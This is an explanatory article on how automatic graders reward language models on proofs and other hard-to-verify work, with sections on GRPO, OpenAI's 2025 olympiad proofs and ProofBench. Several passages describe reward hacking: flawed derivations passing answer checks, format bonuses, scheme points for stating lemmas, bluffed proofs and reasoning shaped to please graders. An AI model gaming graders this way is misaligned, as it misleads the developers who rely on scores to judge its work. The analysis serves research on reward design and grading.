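# Reward signals for work that is hard to verify, and how automatic graders shape what models write

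## How a model is trained on work that has no answer to check

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model attempts a task, a program scores the attempts, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. The model being trained is the *policy*, and any program that scores it is a *grader*. When the task is a sum or a multiple-choice question, the grader can compare the last line of the attempt with an answer key. A multi-page proof, a piece of medical advice or an essay has no answer key. To train a model on such work, developers have to build a grader that judges the writing itself, usually from another language model, and the policy learns to produce whatever that grader scores highly. A proof's score, for example, depends partly on the mathematics and partly on layout, length, tone and the policy's remarks about its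 own correctness.

The learning signal comes from comparing attempts at the same problem. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the example of a model that attempts one problem eight times. The model learns only if some attempts succeed and others fail, because the optimiser needs both successes to move towards and failures to move away from. Each attempt gets a single score with no explanation, and the usual methods apply that score to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt, so the headings of a high-scoring proof are credited along with its decisive lemma.

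### What a final-answer check misses

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the simplest reward for mathematics as 1 if the final number is correct and 0 otherwise. Researchers call a reward determined by a mechanical check a *verifiable reward*. It takes almost no computation, and a confident tone doesn't affect it. But because the check covers only the final number, a solution that reaches the right number through a wrong argument can still receive a reward of 1.

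Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 hard physics questions, and labelled the final answer and the first false step separately. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step, roughly one in six. An answer check would reward all 24 in full. They were not necessarily lucky guesses, because the label marks the first false claim anywhere in the working, whether or not the answer depends on it. The lead author adjudicated the label for 16 of the 24.

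*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) reports worse cases from the AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers. Two language models sorted 239 attempts with correct answers by rigour, with a separate category for attempts whose argument depended on a flaw. The paper classes the attempts in that category as *reward hacking*, which means gaining reward through a weakness in the grader without doing the intended task better. The weakness here is that the grader never checks the derivation.

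Many theorems also have no final answer to match. A valid proof that there are infinitely many primes ends with the same statement as a failed one, so the ending can't show which is correct. The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave these two reasons for moving beyond final-answer rewards in its DeepSeekMath-V2 system.

Grading a proof then means judging its argument, and how hard that is depends on the language the proof is written in. A *formal proof* is written in a language such as Lean, which a small program checks line by line. A *natural-language proof* is written in ordinary mathematical prose, which no program can check directly. Such prose skips steps, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* observes that deciding whether a skipped step is acceptable takes nearly complete background knowledge.

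How well a proof is written is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts marked university-level proofs by five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Many of the proofs received about three-quarters of full marks. They were well structured and plausible, but a few subtle gaps made them invalid. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) ranks models on the quality of their correct proofs. When it instead included every solution with a correct final answer, the solutions that helped Gemini 3 Flash most were ones that reached the answer without justifying it.

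### The kinds of grader

A mechanical check reads something a program can parse and returns pass or fail. The input may be a final answer to compare with a key, code to run against tests, or a formal proof. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, train on Lean proofs with a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof of the stated theorem and 0 if it does not. Lean checks every step, so a wrong derivation gets no reward. Checks against an answer key can fail more easily than they appear to, because the same formula can be written correctly in many ways. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, gathered 168 cases in which math-verify, a common rule-based checker, and OpenAI's model o3 gave different verdicts on whether an answer was equivalent to the key. Human labels matched o3's verdict in 94% of them.

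A scalar reward model reads a problem and a response and returns one number, without giving reasons. The usual method has been to train it on pairs of responses in which a person preferred one to the other, widening the gap between their scores. The number therefore reflects correctness only as far as those people's preferences do. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the standard criticism that the learned score is only as good as the coverage of the preference data, and that the model being trained moves outside that coverage. In their test on eight-sentence biographies, training an 8-billion-parameter model against a reward model raised the share of correct facts from 65% to 72%. Training against a check of every fact raised it to 87%, but required about 439,000 calls to the fact-checker.

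A language model prompted as a judge reads the problem, the response and a set of grading instructions, then gives a verdict, usually after writing an assessment. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) prints several sets of these instructions. One tells the judge to act as a coordinator at the International Mathematical Olympiad and to fail a solution for faults such as a missing case or a theorem applied without checking its hypotheses. The judge must put its verdict, CORRECT or INCORRECT, in a box. A developer can also show the judge two responses at once and ask it to score each. Aggarwal and colleagues run every such pair in both orders, since a judge's preference can depend on which response comes first.

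The judge may also get the reference answer, but this doesn't always help it find errors. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models look for errors in the physics solutions, with and without an answer certified as correct. With the certified answer, the share of errors the models caught in solutions that ended wrong rose by 30 percentage points. The researchers found no improvement on solutions that had a right answer but a false step in the reasoning. Much of the models' apparent checking of the reasoning was checking of the answer. When the researchers certified a solution's own wrong answer as correct, the rate at which seven of the models flagged an error fell by 66 percentage points, although the reasoning was unchanged.

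A rubric breaks the verdict into a list of criteria, often with weights. A rubric for a proof is usually called a *marking scheme*. In *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the judge reads the question, the response and one criterion at a time, and returns True or False. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. Developers have used rubrics in fields such as medical consultation, where no single answer is right. Somebody still has to write the list, and Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can complete it, because the test cases for a serious program are endless and it is unclear whether handling even numbers should count for more than handling primes.

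The last kind is a verifier that has itself been trained with reinforcement learning. It reads the same material as a prompted judge and writes out its reasons before giving a score, but its developers have rewarded it for scores that match known labels. Aggarwal and colleagues built one from Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They collected attempts by the small policy they meant to train, had a larger model label each attempt correct or incorrect, and gave the verifier a reward of 1 whenever its score agreed with the label. The finished verifier then graded the policy, and only its score, not its written reasons, was used in the policy's reward.

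The policy, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, averaged 35.2% on five competition benchmarks before this training. Training raised the average to 36.1% with the best of three scalar reward models, 41.9% with the same 32-billion-parameter model prompted as a judge, and 43.4% with the trained verifier. This is decent evidence that a grader that reasons in writing gives a better signal than one that outputs only a number. The evidence is weaker for proofs because the benchmarks score final answers. The verifier's labels came from another language model, so it may well have learned that model's mistakes too.

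### GRPO and the tied group

An optimiser still has to turn these scores into changes to the policy. The standard method for reasoning models is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each problem the policy writes a group of $G$ attempts, which earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The method then gives each attempt an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

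Suppose the policy writes four natural-language proofs of one theorem and all four are wrong. The grader gives them nothing for correctness, but it gives 0.1 to each of the two that have headings. The table compares this group with another in which two proofs are right, two are wrong, and headings don't affect the scores.

| Group | Rewards | Mean | Deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four wrong proofs, two with headings | 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
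| Two right proofs, two wrong | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

The advantages are identical in the two groups. Without the bonus for headings, the four rewards in the first group would be equal and the model would learn nothing from them. With the bonus, the advantages favour headings as strongly as they favour correct proofs in the second group. Shrinking the bonus to 0.01 would leave the advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation would shrink in proportion. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which changes ±1 to ±0.87 in both rows.) *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two attempts per group, the division preserves only which reward was larger.

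Gwak and Ritter (2026) derive the general result in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*. They added an extra reward, with a weight of 0.1, to a reward for agreeing with the majority answer, and showed that the weight almost cancels when every attempt in the group gives the same answer. They caution that equal advantages do not guarantee equal changes to the model's parameters, which also depend on other parts of the training rule, and that the weight does not cancel in a mixed group. If one of the four proofs is right and plain, one is wrong with headings, and two are wrong and plain, the advantages are about +1.72, −0.42, −0.65 and −0.65. Correctness matters most in that case, and the headings only reduce the penalty for a wrong proof.

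When all the answers in a group tie on correctness, even a small preference for form determines which ones are rewarded more, so the frequency of ties matters. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick give the probability of a tie as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the policy's chance of success on the problem and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. If the policy solves a problem one time in twenty, a group of eight will tie about 66% of the time. They put the rate at 44% across the 215,608 problems of a large mathematics dataset. Ties are most common on problems that are far too hard or far too easy for the policy, and developers want to train on hard proofs.

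Graders that return fractions produce fewer exact ties, but the same division magnifies small differences between their scores. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats this as a problem of noise, because a scalar reward model gives similar responses slightly different scores, partly at random, and the division turns those differences into full-sized advantages. Removing the division improved the quality of the trained model's responses, but made little difference for sparse rewards without noise. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports that one run with fractional rewards diverged under the division, but another trained normally once it included a control on length. The paper calls the divergence a worst case.

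Several variants of GRPO skip dividing by the standard deviation. They include Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") and, in effect, the older leave-one-out method, RLOO. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also lists DeepSeek-V3.2. Without the division, headings in the example above would contribute ±0.05 and correctness ±0.5, which is presumably the ratio the developer intended. DAPO, another popular variant, keeps the division and discards groups whose deviation is zero. The bonus for headings makes the deviation non-zero, so DAPO would keep the group of four wrong proofs unless its filter used correctness alone. He and colleagues filter on correctness when they use an extra reward of their own. They skip the groups that tie on correctness before adding the extra reward, so that it cannot dominate a batch.

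Dropping the division can keep a model from learning a format the developer wants. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for placing its reasoning, calls and answer inside prescribed tags. Standard GRPO raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 5% to 76%. Without the division, the share was 0%, averaged over five runs, while accuracy on the task was nearly the same. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training, but a simpler explanation is possible. The reward for correct calls ranged from −3 to 3 and the one for format only from 0 to 1, so without the division, format may have had less effect on training when all the outputs in a group scored the same on correctness.

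### Three routes from the grader to the form

The tags in that experiment are an example of a *format reward*, an explicit rule that gives a reward only if the output has a prescribed shape. The developer wrote the rule, so anyone with the code can see why outputs take that shape. The rule can still have more effect than the developer wanted, because shape is easier to learn than mathematics. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. One model reached a full score for length within about 100 steps, while its correctness dipped. With a larger model, halving the weight on length barely changed how often outputs ran over the limit. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. If the bonus for headings had the same condition, all four wrong proofs would score zero.

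Grading instructions can also shape a model's writing less directly. The olympiad coordinator's instructions contain no rule about layout, but under them a proof fails if it applies a theorem without verifying its hypotheses. Training against such a judge would plausibly favour proofs that spell out every hypothesis, perhaps under a label so that the judge is unlikely to miss it. The cause is in the prompt, but connecting a line of the prompt to a habit in the model's writing takes some argument.

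A judge or reward model may score confident prose above hesitant prose, or long answers above short ones, even though neither preference was intended or written into its code or prompt. To find such a preference, researchers can hold the content fixed, change one other feature, and see whether the score changes. Yeadon and colleagues used a similar method when they swapped the certified answers, but they changed the answer and kept the style fixed.

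Whether any of this is reward hacking depends on what the developer wanted to reward. A policy that writes headings because its developer deliberately rewarded them is not exploiting anything. It is reward hacking if the marks were meant for correct mathematics and the headings earn them by making a grader mistake a well-organised wrong proof for a right one. The finished text looks the same in either case, so telling them apart requires the reward code, the grading prompt or an experiment on the grader.

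## OpenAI's 2025 olympiad proofs and the dispute over their odd style

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached the gold-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where school pupils write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces posts in which Alexander Wei, who led the work, described the conditions. The model worked from the official problem statements in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in natural language. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and agreed on a score of 35 out of 42, with full marks on five problems and none on the sixth.

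Wei's colleague Noam Brown attributed the result to new techniques for "hard-to-verify tasks". Some kind of grader must therefore have scored long mathematical prose during training, but OpenAI has not described it. The posted proofs read unlike anything earlier models had written, and people soon began guessing from their style how the grader worked.

### What OpenAI left out

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) collects the team's posts, including one in which OpenAI's Jerry Tworek wrote that the team had done "very little IMO-specific work" and used "no evaluation harness". Brown added that the team had collected, curated and trained on high-quality mathematical data. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, he said the system also ran computation in parallel, with several agents involved, but that he probably couldn't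 go into the exact techniques.

On the reward there is almost nothing. When Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) asked how the team had trained the model, Wei gave only a general description of reinforcement learning. The third team member, Sheryl Hsu, came closest to a disclosure when she listed "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers" among the project's general-purpose results. She didn't say whether the grader was a prompted judge or a trained verifier, whether it had a reference solution or a marking scheme, or whether clear writing earned anything. (For DeepSeekMath-V2, by contrast, the developer has published the proof reward, which combines a trained verifier with a required self-evaluation.)

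In *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that there seemed to be a special verifier model, "according to Neel Nanda". Nanda replied that he wasn't sure where he had supposedly claimed that, and the commenter withdrew it.

The mathematician Terence Tao complained more broadly about undisclosed methods. He pointed out that a team of six students would do far better if their leader could collect six solutions to each problem and submit only the best. If OpenAI's system wrote several drafts and chose among them, the selection method would have affected the style of the published proofs as well as the score.

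### The text of the proofs

Problem 3 concerns functions $f$ on the positive integers for which $f(a)$ divides $b^a - f(b)^{f(a)}$ for all $a$ and $b$. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) quotes a passage from OpenAI's solution showing that, unless $f(n) = n$ for every $n$, no odd prime divides any value of $f$. The passage begins "Suppose n with odd prime r | f(n)", where the bar means "divides", and introduces its conclusion with "difference -1 mod r, impossible. So cannot. So indeed:".

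In ordinary prose the argument would go like this. Suppose an odd prime $r$ divides $f(n)$. The condition with $a = n$ and $b = r$ implies that $f(n)$ divides $r^n - f(r)^{f(n)}$, so $r$ divides that difference too. An earlier step gave $f(r) = 1$, so $r$ divides $r^n - 1$. But $r$ also divides $r^n$, so it would have to divide 1, which is impossible.

OpenAI's version is logically complete, but it drops articles and verbs and refers to earlier results by labels such as "Obs O". It also proves that $r$ divides $n$ but never uses this fact. A student writing out a clean copy would probably have cut that line.

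An advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved the same five problems as OpenAI's model. According to Google DeepMind (2025), IMO coordinators marked its proofs by the same criteria as the students' work. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, reported that the graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". Colin Fraser, who read both systems' answers to one problem, found Google's difficult but possible to follow and OpenAI's impenetrable.

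Marcus (2025) gives the most detailed comparison in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. They thought DeepMind's proofs could go into a textbook with little editing. OpenAI's reminded them of a talk by a mathematician inexperienced at speaking, who "regularly mutters reassurances to themselves". On problem 2, DeepMind's system gave a classical geometric proof, while OpenAI's turned the figure into equations and manipulated them for more than 300 lines. OpenAI's answers to problems 1 and 4 were also considerably longer and less well structured. However, Epoch AI found that the two systems used similar logic on problem 1. Both used paragraphs of algebra for a step that Evan Chen, the coach of the US team, covers in a sentence.

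DeepMind also gave its model a curated collection of high-quality solutions and general hints on how to approach IMO problems. Those solutions could account for its proofs' polish whatever style the grader rewarded, so the difference in style doesn't establish that the two companies' graders rewarded different things.

### Explanations for the style

One commenter in the LessWrong thread attributed the style to whatever OpenAI used to automatically score work in hard-to-verify domains. The commenter reasoned that the reward function would have received the entire proof during training, so the training loop optimised the shape of the proofs. Alex Meiburg suggested a possible mechanism in *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*, a thread that Asher (2025) started on the Lean community's chat server. He complained that other models hide invalid steps behind phrases like "by a standard result". A terse, explicit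 proof is awkward to read but may be easier to verify.

If this is right, the grader should score a clipped proof higher than a smooth one with the same mathematics. Anyone with access to the grader could test this in an afternoon by comparing the original proofs with more readable versions. Brown told Sequoia Capital that ChatGPT could rewrite the proofs this way and leave them correct. A more demanding test would be to train two copies of a model against graders with different preferences and see whether their styles diverge.

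Other commenters thought that the model was saving tokens. Developers pay for every token, so they have reason to favour short sequences that still reach correct answers. If so, the style should become more clipped as the penalty on length rises, which a developer could test by varying only that penalty. The published proofs fit this explanation poorly. Wei told Scientific American that some run to five or ten pages, and the unused step and repeated reassurances also use tokens. Pressure on length could have shortened the sentences without shortening the argument, but then it is odd that the filler remained.

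A commenter also objected that any such pressure would fall on the *chain of thought*, the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer, but OpenAI had posted only the final solutions. Someone replied that habits might carry over from the working into the answer.

A related proposal is that the system improves a proof over many rounds. Each draft would take up room in the next round, creating pressure to keep drafts short, and OpenAI may then have skipped a clean-up pass at the end. If so, the posted proofs should look like the system's intermediate drafts, and a version of the system that writes only one draft should produce fuller sentences. Brown confirmed in the interview that the clean-up was skipped, saying the team discussed posting versions that ChatGPT had tidied but chose the originals for transparency. It remains unknown whether the system worked through successive drafts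 and whether anything kept them short.

Several people in the thread doubted that the style had anything to do with this particular grader. A commenter named Rauno thought it resembled the chains of thought that Baker and colleagues had published earlier in 2025, and that it could plausibly result from a lot of reinforcement learning. Another, Mikhail, insisted that models trained this way write exactly like this. A user who had often asked OpenAI's o3 for proofs disagreed, because o3 wrote very differently. Someone replied that users see o3's final output, not its chain of thought. The thread ended with the suggestion that a model's answers look like its chain of thought unless someone trains them to look nice, and that nobody had yet done so for this model.

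This account predicts clipped proofs even from a model whose grader only compared final answers with a key, which could be tested on a small open model. The team's statements support this account better than the others. Wei called the style "a little atrocious" and explained that a small team hadn't optimised as hard for human readability, although OpenAI knows how to do it. Brown described the model's working as full of "good" when it was confident and question marks when it wasn't, and Hsu remembered "No progress. Hard." This resembles the style of the published proofs. However, a commenter noted that the chain of thought in OpenAI's o1 announcement has grammatically complete sentences, which is evidence against this account.

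This evidence doesn't rule out the grader as a cause of the style. If the posted text is like the text that earned reward in training, a grader that scored polished prose much higher would have trained the model out of writing "So cannot. So indeed:". So the grader either rewarded the clipped style or penalized it little, if at all. The second seems more likely to me, but only an experiment on the grader could settle the question.

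### Problem 6 and the reward for giving up

The model submitted nothing for problem 6, by far the hardest of the set. Hsu said it was disappointing to spend a lot of computation on the problem and get "No answer", but better than getting an invented solution. Wei wrote that the model "knew" it had no correct solution, and that this ability was one of the early signs that made the team excited about the research. Brown gave another example, from a Stanford mathematician who had been sending him the same problem with each new release. The new model still couldn't solve it, but it now recognised that it couldn't.

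An IMO contestant has no reason to hold back a doubtful proof, since a wrong one costs nothing and might earn a point. The same goes for a model in training if a correct proof earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Suppose that the model can't solve a problem and that its grader accepts a share $q$ of wrong proofs by mistake. Bluffing then earns $q$ on average and "No answer" earns nothing, so training favours the bluff. With a penalty $c$ for each rejected proof, the average for bluffing becomes

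$$q - (1-q)\,c,$$

which is negative only when $c$ is greater than $q/(1-q)$. A grader that accepts one wrong proof in ten would need a penalty above about 0.11.

OpenAI may have used a penalty of this kind, given some reward for an honest "No answer", or had a separate component withhold proofs that looked weak. Any of these could have produced the blank on problem 6, which is weak evidence that the system included more than a reward for proofs that a grader accepts.

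### Are olympiad proofs hard to verify?

Brown called the proofs hard to verify because they run to pages and take experts hours to grade, whereas an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A sceptic in the LessWrong thread disagreed, arguing that a program can in principle check a proof easily once someone has translated it into a formal language, and that training may have succeeded by exploiting this. Specialised systems such as DeepMind's AlphaProof had already done well on IMO problems. The sceptic added that being well written is one property of proofs that is hard to verify, and that OpenAI's model had "sure failed at that".

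A defender answered that Brown only meant "substantially harder to verify" than a numerical answer, which a program can compare with the correct one. OpenAI's models had been much better at numerical problems than at proofs, as one would expect if the available rewards had held them back. The defender conceded that "hours to grade" was probably an exaggeration for IMO problems, and had no strong view on whether the method would work elsewhere. The sceptic thought that whether it would work elsewhere was the only question that mattered, because the important tasks are things like acting sensibly in the real world.

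The translation argument is weaker than it looks because translations of prose into Lean are themselves notoriously hard to check automatically, as Jason Rute noted in Asher's thread. A faulty translation can yield a valid formal proof of the wrong statement. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that the start-up Harmonic posted some formal proofs of these problems that its model had generated. But Harmonic's model wrote in Lean from the start, so its success doesn't show that a program could have marked OpenAI's prose.

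Brown is therefore right that the reward is hard to build in practice, but the sceptic has the stronger argument about generality. Wei himself told Scientific American that mathematics is "fairly objective", and that readers agree about a proof more easily than about a poem. Olympiad proofs take a lot of work to mark, but competent markers reach the same mark, as OpenAI's three medallists did, so a grader has a definite standard to meet. Success on these proofs is weak evidence about essays or business advice, where experts disagree about what a good answer is.

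### Which text the grader reads

In September 2026 OpenAI stated that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought. The practice has a safety rationale. If a grader scored the chain of thought, the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well, and people reading it would learn less about how the model reached its answer.

Training still affects a model's working when the grader can't see it. The working shares the score of the whole attempt, so training reinforces whatever reasoning came before a high-scoring proof, regardless of whether that reasoning looks tidy or sounds confident. A program can also count the working's tokens and penalise length without a grader reading it. In the final answer, the grader's preferences in layout and tone affect the score directly. Because the same parameters produce both texts, a habit that training strengthens in one can turn up in the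 other.

If OpenAI already worked this way in 2025, the odd proofs were part of the text that the grader read. Comparing proofs and hidden working from successive stages of training would then help to decide between the explanations. If the grader gave higher scores to the clipped style, the proofs should have become more clipped over time, even where the working stayed wordy. If the style came from the working, it should have appeared there first.

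## ProofBench and the accuracy of automatic proof graders

Researchers test a proof grader by giving it proofs that experts have already marked and comparing the two sets of marks. Nobody outside OpenAI can test whatever graded its 2025 olympiad model in training, but several groups have tested graders built from available models. Their results show which mistakes such graders make, and therefore what a policy trained with them might learn.

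### How ProofBench works

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, a test set of 145 problems from six competitions, including the IMO, the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem, for a total of 435. Experts with olympiad or Putnam experience marked each proof from 0 to 7. The average mark was 2.38 and the median was 1.

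The experts used marking schemes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written from the official solutions. For problem 2 of USAMO 2025, the scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three later steps, and it caps the total at 5 if the proof of the key lemma is flawed. The experts could also credit a valid approach missing from the scheme. They judged about 85% of the schemes to be reasonable. In an early review, they complained mainly that many schemes gave points for merely stating a lemma or formula. If such a scheme were used as a training reward, a policy could collect those points without proving anything.

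Two averages summarise how well a grader agrees with the experts. If $y_i$ is the experts' mark for proof $i$ and $\hat y_i$ is the grader's, then over $n$ proofs

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat y_i - y_i|, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat y_i - y_i).$$

The error is the average size of the disagreement, in points. The bias is positive for a generous grader and negative for a harsh one. A grader can have zero bias and still mark every proof wrongly, because marks that are too high cancel marks that are too low.

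Experts disagree too. When two experts marked the same proof, their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. They could consult an AI-written assessment while marking, which may have brought their marks closer to those of the automatic graders.

### What makes a grader more accurate

Ma and colleagues prompted six models to mark the proofs, with and without the official reference solution and the marking scheme. The table gives each grader's error in points.

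| Grader model | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The paper concludes that the choice of model matters much more than the documents it receives. That is true if GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, is included. The other five differ by less than 0.3 points once they have a marking scheme, while the scheme cuts each one's error by at least 0.6 points.

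A reference solution helps a grader that has no other guidance. Adding one to a marking scheme improved only o3's grading, and all six models gave higher marks on average with both. One possible reason for the higher marks is that a flawed proof looks better beside a correct proof it resembles. Yeadon and colleagues found something similar in physics, where a certified answer didn't help models find false steps in solutions that reached the correct answer.

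The grader's instructions mattered less. With both documents, o3 did best when the prompt let it credit alternative approaches, with an error of 0.96, against 1.10 when the prompt told it to follow the scheme strictly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better under the strict prompt, by about a tenth of a point. A two-step procedure of listing errors and then giving a mark helped o4-mini but made o3 less accurate.

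Ma and colleagues ran the o3 grader five times and took the median grade, which reduced its error from an average of 0.98 for single runs to 0.93. They call this version ProofGrader. Its grades are within one point of the experts' grades on 77.7% of proofs.

Part of that agreement comes from the grader using the same marking scheme as the experts. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a new set of schemes from the same prompt, the error of a single o3 run rose from 0.96 to 1.16. The higher figure is probably a better guide for a developer who trains on new problems, because no expert has marked anything with the schemes for those problems.

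A low error can also mean that the test was easy. ProofGrader's error fell to 0.43 on proofs by two much weaker models, but about 70% of those proofs earned 0, and the average mark was about 0.85. A program that gave every proof 0 would be useless as a reward, because a policy can't learn from a constant score, yet its error would have been about 0.85, roughly half that of o3 without either document (1.76).

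### A nearly correct proof

Problem 4 of the 2025 IMO shows what a coarser score loses. The task is to find every possible first term of a sequence of positive integers, each with at least three proper divisors (divisors other than the number itself). Each term after the first is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the previous term.

A solution shows first that every term must be a multiple of 6. The two largest proper divisors of such a term $N$ are $N/2$ and $N/3$, and there are three cases for the next one:

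- If 4 divides $N$, it is $N/4$, and the next term is $13N/12$. Each such step uses up a factor of 12, so these steps must eventually stop.
- If 5 divides $N$ but 4 doesn't, it is $N/5$, and the next term is $31N/30$. That number is odd, so it can't be a multiple of 6, and this case is impossible.
- Otherwise it is $N/6$, and since $N/2 + N/3 + N/6 = N$, the sequence stays constant from then on.

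The possible first terms are therefore $6 \cdot 12^k \cdot m$, where $k \ge 0$ and neither 2 nor 5 divides $m$.

Ma and colleagues describe a model's proof of this result that experts gave 6 out of 7. Their seven-point grader also gave it 6, taking off a point for a minor arithmetic slip. It gave credit for the check that the claimed values work, the argument that the terms are multiples of 6 and the analysis of how the sequence moves. A binary grader, which can only pass or fail a proof, found one incorrect inequality and one false auxiliary claim and failed it.

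The binary verdict is defensible, since a proof with a false claim in it isn't strictly correct, but it gives that proof the same 0 as a blank page. Suppose a policy makes four attempts at the problem, which earn 6, 1, 0 and 0 out of seven. A binary grader fails all four, so their advantages are all zero and GRPO gets no training signal from the group. With the seven-point marks, the advantages are about +1.71, −0.30, −0.70 and −0.70, so training reinforces the nearly complete proof.

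Ma and colleagues also measured how well each grader picks the best of several proofs. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Experts gave the proofs that ProofGrader ranked highest an average score of 4.14, compared with 2.48 for those a binary grader chose and 4.62 for the best proof of each problem. However, the binary graders in this comparison had at most a reference solution, while ProofGrader also had a marking scheme, so some of the improvement must come from the scheme rather than the finer scale.

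### Errors planted in correct proofs

At least half of the proofs in ProofBench scored 0 or 1, so a grader can do fairly well by recognising hopeless attempts. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, set a harder test. They took correct solutions to the six problems of USAMO 2025, chose a target mark at random, and introduced errors that would reduce the score to that mark under the marking scheme. An error in a fundamental step lost more points because later steps depended on it. This produced 48 solutions, which two annotators marked. The most common planted errors were logical gaps (27) and misapplied theorems (18), and there were also conceptual errors, calculation errors and incomplete justifications.

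The graders tended to mark proofs with these errors too generously. Of the 20 model configurations that the study tested with both the reference solution and the marking scheme, 18 gave higher marks than the experts on average. GPT-5's marks were about 1.0 point too high, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 1.4 and GPT-4o's 3.1. These averages don't show how often a grader missed an error, because they also reflect errors that it noticed but penalised too little. GPT-5's grading error was 1.51 points, compared with 1.06 on ProofBench when it also had a reference solution and a marking scheme. The prompts and problems differ, but the gap suggests that an otherwise sound proof with a few flaws is harder to mark than a typical failed attempt.

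The study mainly measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements most. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 if the grader's marks match the experts' no better than they would if shuffled at random. The two annotators scored 0.76 against each other. No model reached 0.70 when given both documents, and the best model scored 0.53 without them.

Giving graders both the reference solution and the scheme raised agreement by 0.06 on average, but GPT-5-mini and the small open model Qwen3-8B did better without them. The documents also changed the direction of some graders' mistakes. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave over a point too much with them and about half a point too little without them. That fits the idea that a reference solution makes a proof that closely resembles it look right. But the study supplied the reference and the scheme together, so ProofBench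 is better evidence on the effect of the reference alone.

Ospanov and colleagues also tried MABGrader, a more elaborate way of combining calls to one model. The model writes a justification for each of the eight possible marks, then rates how fair the justifications are. An algorithm allocates most of the remaining calls to the marks whose justifications have rated well. With Gemini 3 Pro Preview, this raised agreement to 0.63, from 0.46 for a majority vote over 16 runs of ProofGrader's prompt. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agreement stayed at 0.66.

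### Training a grader on varied proofs

The graders discussed so far are all general models with a prompt. In *ProofVerifier* (earlier titled *Proof-RM*), Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters to pass or fail a proof. The hard part is finding enough wrong proofs with reliable labels, because competitions publish only correct ones.

To make the proofs as varied as possible, the researchers had four models write proofs from scratch, rephrase official solutions, or fill in key steps removed from those solutions. The last method produces subtle gaps in an otherwise normal proof. Three models then judged each proof five times in total, and the researchers kept a proof only if all five verdicts agreed. People checked samples from each combination of problem source, method and author model, and discarded the whole combination if the labels were too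 often wrong. They kept 18 of the 30 combinations. The final training set had 20,904 proofs, including official solutions, students' work and deliberately empty answers.

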